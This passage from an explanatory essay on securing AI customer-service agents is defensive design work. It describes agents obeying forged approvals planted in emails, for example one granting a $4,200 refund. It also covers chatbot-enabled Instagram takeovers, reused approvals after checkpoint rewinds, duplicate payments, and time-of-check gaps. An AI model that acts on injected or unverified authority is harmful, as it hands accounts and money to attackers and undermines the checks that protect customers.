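Checking barely improved the safe rate. In the shop, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 21.2 per cent of tasks without a checker, but never safely. With a checker that had the shop's rules, it succeeded in 21.5 per cent of tasks, and safely in 0.6 per cent. The best safe rate in any set-up was 5.3 per cent. Checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

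The paper explains this as a failure to recover. It reports that the checker caught up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but that the agent then rarely found a permitted way to finish. If the checker caught nearly everything, few successes should have been unsafe, yet the reported rates imply roughly 290 unsafe successes in the 1,980 checked runs. The software ran the last proposal anyway after three rejections, which breaks complete mediation, but this happened in only 28 of those runs. The checker must therefore have missed most of the violations behind the unsafe successes.

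Many of the violations involved made-up identifiers, like the invented name and postcode that the shop's lookup accepted. The paper proposes that code should reject any identifier that didn't appear in an earlier tool result, which would catch an invented order number. But a customer has to give her name and postcode before the first lookup, so the code would also need to search her messages for those.

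The results may not apply to larger models. PolicyGuard also used a model as the checker, and its agents became safer without completing fewer of the tasks that required an action. Agent-C improved both compliance and task completion. A checker can therefore be worth using, but only if it catches violations reliably and the agent can do something useful after the checker blocks an action.

### Delay and repeated checks

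A model takes time to read a conversation. PolicyGuard's checks had a median delay of 7.9 seconds with GPT-5.4, 11.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Including the extra conversation after blocks, the average task took 13, 19 and 45 seconds longer, respectively. A customer typing in a chat window might tolerate these delays, but eight seconds of silence is a long time on the phone. The cost was no more than two US cents per conversation.

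Using a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, as the checker cut the median delay to 2.6 seconds and hardly lengthened the average task. With this checker, GPT-5.4's success rate as the agent was 52 per cent, compared with 58 per cent with the larger checker and 46 per cent with none.

Looking up a row in the bank's database normally takes a few milliseconds, which is fast enough for the application to check the step record every time. Agent-C does more work than that, and with closed models each rejected call requires processing the whole prompt again. For a single rule like Dana's, the bank could put the lookup inside the address tool and would not need a solver.

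### Turning away the right customer

Checks written in code can also be too strict. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which uses a model to write ordinary code that checks the inputs of each tool call. ToolGuard can look up records but has no access to the conversation, and it blocked 71 to 79 per cent of attempted changes. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed 13 on its own, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with PolicyGuard.

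Part of the difference came from the message each guard returned after blocking an action. ToolGuard returned a fixed error, and agents often retried blindly. PolicyGuard named the missing step, so the agent could ask the customer for it. Code can do this too, if the address tool returns the status from Dana's record when it blocks a change. The message should name the missing step without helping an impostor, which is why Rory's verification tool doesn't reveal which detail was wrong.

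PolicyGuard also made mistakes. With Gemini as the checker, it rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". In another case, it required the agent to offer insurance again, with the price and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. Gemini had completed both tasks in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but with it completed the first task once and the second twice in four attempts each.

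Some of these errors came from the checklists, which a model had written from the airline's policy. The researchers compared the checklists with the policy by hand and found that they covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly, and left out the rule against changing cabin class after the customer has taken one of the flights. The checklists also listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers. PolicyGuard's checker also has the original policy, so it may catch such an error. Code has only the translated rule, so it applies any mistake in that rule to every customer. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models can translate written policies into Agent-C's rules, but a person should compare the result with the policy before the bank relies on it.

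Even a perfect check will block some honest customers. If the bank still has Dana's old phone number, she can't receive the code, and the application will correctly refuse her every time. Rory's callers could always reach a person, and Dana similarly needs another way to prove who she is, such as showing her passport at a branch. The branch's system could then record a pass that the address tool accepts.

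## What can still go wrong when the record is kept outside the conversation?

A person locked out of a social media account, like a bank customer whose phone number is out of date, needs another way to prove who they are. Meta gave an AI assistant the job of helping locked-out users, and in the spring of 2026 thieves used it to take over Instagram accounts. The fault was in what the system checked, and no published account of the case mentions a forged turn, a lost message or a misleading summary.

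### The Instagram takeovers

The assistant could help people recover an account, including by emailing them a password reset. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that hackers posted on Telegram, in which someone asked the assistant to link another person's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code led to a password reset.

Meta gave a slightly different explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The company wrote that the support tool itself "worked properly" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". That code should have compared the email address the requester gave with the one on the account, but it didn't, so the system sent a reset link to whatever address the requester supplied.

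In both versions, the message went to an address the requester had chosen. Receiving it proved that she could read email there, but it was no evidence that she owned the account.

A step record alone would not have stopped this. If a trusted program sends a code to an address the thief picked and the thief types it back correctly, the program records a genuine match without breaking any rule about who may write the entry. Dana's bank guards against this by sending the code to the number on file. But if the person typing as Dana can first ask the assistant to replace that number, the code check gives no protection. The bank has to guard a change of phone number at least as strictly as a change of payout address, and it could refuse payout address changes for a few days after the number changes.

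Whittaker (2026) writes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the chatbot was tricked, while Meta blames ordinary code. Meta has an interest in defending its assistant, but both accounts can be true. The assistant passed on a request that it should have questioned, and the software behind it carried the request out. Making the missing comparison would have stopped all the thieves, whereas an assistant that questioned more requests might have stopped some of them.

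The sources also conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, stopped the hackers. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reported that the method worked even on accounts with this protection, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* also reported that the hackers had bypassed it. Meta said in its letter that thieves could log in only where the owner had not switched it on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers also said their method failed on protected accounts. Since Meta and the hackers agree on this, they are probably right.

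The dates are less certain. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and, in a filing in Maine, dated the first takeovers to around 17 April, but Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. A Meta spokesman said on 1 June that the company had fixed it, yet more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The Maine filing lists 20,225 affected people, though the true number may be lower because some of them may have reset their own passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*.

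Meta switched the assistant off, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the reset links it had produced. Before relaunching the tool, it promised to compare email addresses with existing account information and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Comparing addresses would stop the attack but also turn away an owner who has lost access to the old email address. She needs some other evidence, just as Dana needs her passport. This problem is still relevant because Meta plans to extend account recovery help beyond the United States and Canada, according to Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a Swedish article from September.

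### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. A user who lacked permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

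Hardy called this the confused deputy. The compiler acted for the user but had permissions she lacked, and it used them on her request without detecting that it had done so. Instagram's recovery system had the same problem. It could reset any account's password, and it reset passwords for people who had no claim to the accounts they named.

The tool that changes payout addresses is another such deputy, because it can write to every account at the bank. The application should therefore attach Dana's customer number from her login to each request, and the account system should refuse any account that isn't hers. Hardy favoured a stricter remedy based on capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and give permission to use it. A user could then give the compiler only files she was already allowed to write to. If Dana's pass were a capability, the address tool would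 take the pass instead of an account number, and the pass could refer only to account 417.

### An entry that rests on the model's word

In the Agent-C experiments, the assistant had a tool for recording a customer's confirmation. When an assistant has such a tool, a false message in the chat can become a false entry in the database, and every later check will rely on it.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes research on AI support agents for which companies paid more than $50,000 in rewards for reported flaws. In one example, a customer's email included an invented approval as quoted text. The support software displayed that text as if it were a separate message from staff, and a human colleague reading the same screen would have seen the approval too. The agent treated it as an internal decision to grant a $4,200 refund.

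Suppose such an email says that a branch manager has approved Dana's new address. If the assistant can write "approved by manager", the bank now has an entry with the right account and a plausible time, even though no manager approved the change. The manager should approve or refuse in a separate system, under her own login, and that system should write the entry.

### A pass for one account used on another

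A valid check can still be attached to the wrong person. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attacker who authenticated as himself and then received someone else's data because two programs read the same email address differently. One found the attacker's account, and the other found the victim's. In a related case, the email security system checked one sender address and the agent looked up the customer by another.

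A thief with her own account at Dana's bank could legitimately pass the code check and then try to have that result applied to account 417. Checking that the account belongs to the logged-in customer prevents this only if every component identifies her as the same customer. The application should therefore look up her customer number once, at login, and never again from an address she typed.

Failed attempts need a broader rule than passes do. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an agent that stopped after several wrong codes but counted attempts by the exact text of the email address, so another spelling of the same address allowed three more tries. They also note that a caller may get a new set of attempts by switching from chat to the phone line.

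Dana's pass should count only in the chat where she earned it, but the bank should count failed attempts for the whole account, across every chat, phone call and branch visit. Otherwise, a thief can open another chat and start again. This matters most when the secret is short and doesn't change. The last four digits of a US social security number have 10,000 possible values, so a thief with three guesses per call could try them all in 3,334 calls. A shared count does let a prankster use up Dana's attempts, so the bank would have to leave her a way in that doesn't depend on the code.

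### A pass that ends between the check and the change

Suppose the application reads Dana's pass and finds it valid. A second later, fraud staff revoke it because she has reported her phone stolen, and a second after that the address tool runs. The check was correct when the application made it, but the tool should not have changed the address. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

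Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of this flaw in agents built on language models. They took 66 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks from an existing benchmark, each of which required at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that in 56 of them the agent relied on something it had read earlier that might since have changed. Nobody attacked the agents, so 56 is the number of tasks that gave an opportunity for an attack.

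Three remedies were then tested. Rewriting the user's request only reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found 14 per cent of the gaps in the agent's own plans. Merging two tools into one, so that reading and acting happened in a single call, cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

The paper also reports that the combined remedies reduced the share of runs with a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent, which seems inconsistent with 55 flawed plans out of 66. The figures would be consistent if the researchers counted only the flaws that the detector flagged, because 14 per cent of 55 is about 8 runs, or 12 per cent of 66. For a bank, the useful result is the one on merging the tools.

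The bank can eliminate even the short gap if the step record and the accounts share a database. The application can then use a transaction, a group of operations that the database completes together or not at all. The transaction confirms that Dana's pass is valid, marks it used and changes the address. A revocation that comes before the transaction blocks the change. If it comes afterward, fraud staff can see that the pass was used and restore the old address.

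When the pass and the address are in separate databases, the application should mark the pass as used before it changes the address. If the change then fails, Dana only has to enter another code. If the application changed the address first, a crash between the two steps could leave her with a new address and a pass that still works.

A bank employee might also use an agent that operates web pages, for example one that reads "verified" on a customer's page and then presses a button. The page can change between the agent's plan and its click, so the server behind the button has to check that the customer is verified. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only one study of such check-to-use gaps besides Lilienthal and Hong's, and that study showed the flaw in ten open-source browser agents.

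### A restored session

Agents that work for hours save checkpoints, which are copies of their state, so that a crash doesn't erase all their work. Restoring a checkpoint can bring back a permission that is no longer valid.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, explain why, with a simple model. Let *K* be the set of components that a checkpoint covers. After a restore, the whole system is in the state

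*X* = ((*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sub>*i* ∈ *K*</sub>, (*ρ*<sub>*j*</sub>)<sub>*j* ∉ *K*</sub>, *W*<sub>now</sub>)

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the saved state of component *i*, *ρ*<sub>*j*</sub> is whatever state a component outside the checkpoint happens to be in, and *W*<sub>now</sub> is the outside world at the moment of the restore. These parts can come from different times, so the combination may be one that never existed.

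The paper's main example is a coding agent that removes malware from a set of files, scans the clean files and records a pass. A restore then brings back the infected files but keeps the scan record. The agent can now release the malware as verified, even though nobody has forged anything. The paper also reports attacks on three real agent frameworks, which caused a skipped malware check, unauthorised mail forwarding and a double payment.

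A separate record may not be enough, because what it describes can change while the record survives, as happened in the scan example. Suppose Dana passes her check for one new payout address, and a restore then brings back an earlier draft with a different address. A pass tied to the exact address would not match the restored draft.

More often, though, the separate record protects the bank. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an employee who gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, he rewinds the agent to the point just after the approval, so it has the approval again but no memory of having used it. He then tells it to delete another customer's data. The reuse worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval had a valid signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals.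 Two attempts would be weak evidence about a model's behaviour, but here ordinary code decides the outcome.

In the same study, an agent paid $500, crashed and was restored to a checkpoint from before the payment. It paid again in all 10 trials, but in none of the 10 trials without a restore. The bank's software was supposed to catch duplicates by their reference number, but the model made up a new number each time. Dana's bank could have the application derive the number from her pass, so that a repeated request carries the same number. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions and a small model that compares each new request with it. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a request or be fooled.

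Restoring the step record from a backup can bring back a pass that has already been used. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a widely used product for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot. Suppose Dana passes her check at 14:08 and the bank changes her address at 14:09, which uses up the pass. The database fails at 14:12, and staff restore a copy from 14:08. Her entry now reads "passed" again, with six minutes left. The simplest remedy is to expire every open pass after a restore, though a handful of customers will then have to enter one more code.

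Researchers have paid little attention to undoing changes to an agent's stored memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 that offered any way to do this. It argues that a rollback needs the same checks on authority as any other change.

### A route that skips the check

A bank that guards every tool in its chat can still leave another channel unprotected. The bug Meta described was in one path to a password reset, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that a company's phone line may verify people quite differently from its chat. Some phone systems verify callers by their number, which a caller can fake.

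If Dana's bank builds the action check into the chat application, the person who failed the code check twice can get around it by phone or email. The bank should put the check in the account service that stores the address, so that chat, phone, email and staff tools have to go through it. It can test this without a language model by calling every tool that can change an address for a customer with no recorded pass. If any call succeeds, that tool bypasses the check. The bank should repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool.

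### A compromised runtime

An attacker who takes over a computer that can write to the record can also change the record. Varonis, a security company, found a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer-service chatbots. It told Google in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) gives the technical details, and Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports the findings.

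Dialogflow lets developers add Python code to a chatbot. All the chatbots in a customer's project that used this feature ran their code in the same environment, where the code could overwrite a system file. Somebody with permission to edit one of these chatbots could therefore take control of the others. The replacement file could read whole conversations and session data, and make a chatbot display any reply. The attacker could then restore the chatbot's visible settings, and the customer's logs would not show the attack. It required an employee's editing permission or a stolen staff login. The security company Varonis knows of no real attack before the fix.

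Many developers would keep "code check passed" in the session data. An attacker inside that environment might have been able to change it, although Varonis does not report trying. Dana's bank should run the code comparison and the step record as a separate service with its own credentials. The chat environment can then request a check and read the result, but it lacks the credentials to record a pass.

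Keeping the record outside the conversation doesn't stop whoever controls the chat from talking to Dana. Varonis showed that an attacker could make the chatbot ask users to log in again and then collect what they typed. If Dana types in her one-time code, the attacker can use it to pass the real check, and the record will show a genuine pass from the right program. The text message could reduce the risk by naming the action, such as changing the payout address to an account ending in certain digits. A passkey, a cryptographic key stored on her device, would be stronger because it gives her no code to type into a chat.

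### Steps that leave only weak evidence

A system can check whether a code matches, but nothing outside a person's head can establish whether they understood a warning or gave informed consent.

Suppose a fraudster on the phone persuades Dana that her money is in danger and that she must move her payouts to a "safe" account. She passes the code check herself. The bank warns her about this exact trick, but she confirms that she understands the warning because the fraudster told her to expect it. Every entry in the step record is true, but the money still goes to the fraudster.

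The bank could ask the customer to explain the warning in her own words. That would probably catch some people who hadn't read it, but someone has to judge the answer. A coached customer can repeat a good answer. A patient at the clinic can describe a consent form correctly without understanding what sharing her record will mean for her.

For a similar reason, an approval may not cover what the agent actually does. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe emails that show one text to a human reader and another to an agent. A manager who approves a request in such an email agrees to the text on her screen, but the agent acts on the text it read. The approval screen should therefore show the actual tool call, including the amount and recipient, and the record should tie her approval to those values.

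It helps to record only what the application observed, such as "Warning version 3 displayed for 40 seconds, button pressed at 14:10". "Customer understood the risk" is a conclusion, and a later program might rely on it too heavily. Where the evidence can't be improved, the bank can make a mistake easier to undo, for example by holding the first payment to a new address for two days and telling Dana through her old contact details. For an irreversible step, such as releasing a medical record, a conversation with a member of staff is probably worth the cost.

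### When the protected thing is an answer

In the cases so far, code could check the model's request before the action happened. When the assistant tells the customer something, such as her balance, the reply alone may do all the harm, and there is no tool call left to block. Once private text is in the context, only the model's own judgement keeps it out of the reply.

The application therefore has to act earlier and control what the model sees, as the simulated electricity company did. If the person claiming to be Dana has failed the code check, the tool that fetches statements should return nothing.

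An expiring pass blocks actions more easily than it blocks answers. When Dana's pass runs out after ten minutes, the address tool stops working, but the statements the assistant already fetched are still in the context, and a summary or long-term memory may have copied parts of them. If a thief picks up her phone half an hour later and asks what the assistant said about last month's payments, the assistant can answer without running a tool, so the expired pass doesn't prevent it. The application would have to remove the private material, and anything derived from it, from the context when the pass ends. Starting a new conversation is a crude but reliable way to do that.

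Sending an answer can also be an action. Some of the support agents that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe used one part of an email to find the customer's account and sent the reply to an address in another part, so a stranger could receive it. The bank should send account information only to the contact details on file, even if the message gives different ones, and code can check this.

Withholding data doesn't work when the model can produce the answer from its training. Suppose a medical service gives detailed dosing advice only to registered clinicians. The application can store a validated registration, but it can't remove pharmacology from the model for everyone else. If the prompt says "this user is not a clinician", the model still decides whether to give the advice, and a user may be able to persuade it to.

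The application can instead use the record to choose which service the user reaches. Registered clinicians get the full assistant. Other people get one that answers only from approved leaflets, or a model that refuses such questions whoever asks. The application makes this choice before the model receives the message, so nothing written in the chat can change it. Users might still persuade the restricted service to give a dangerous answer, which can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse a bad change. The designers also have to accept that some clinicians whose registration is out of date will get the restricted service.
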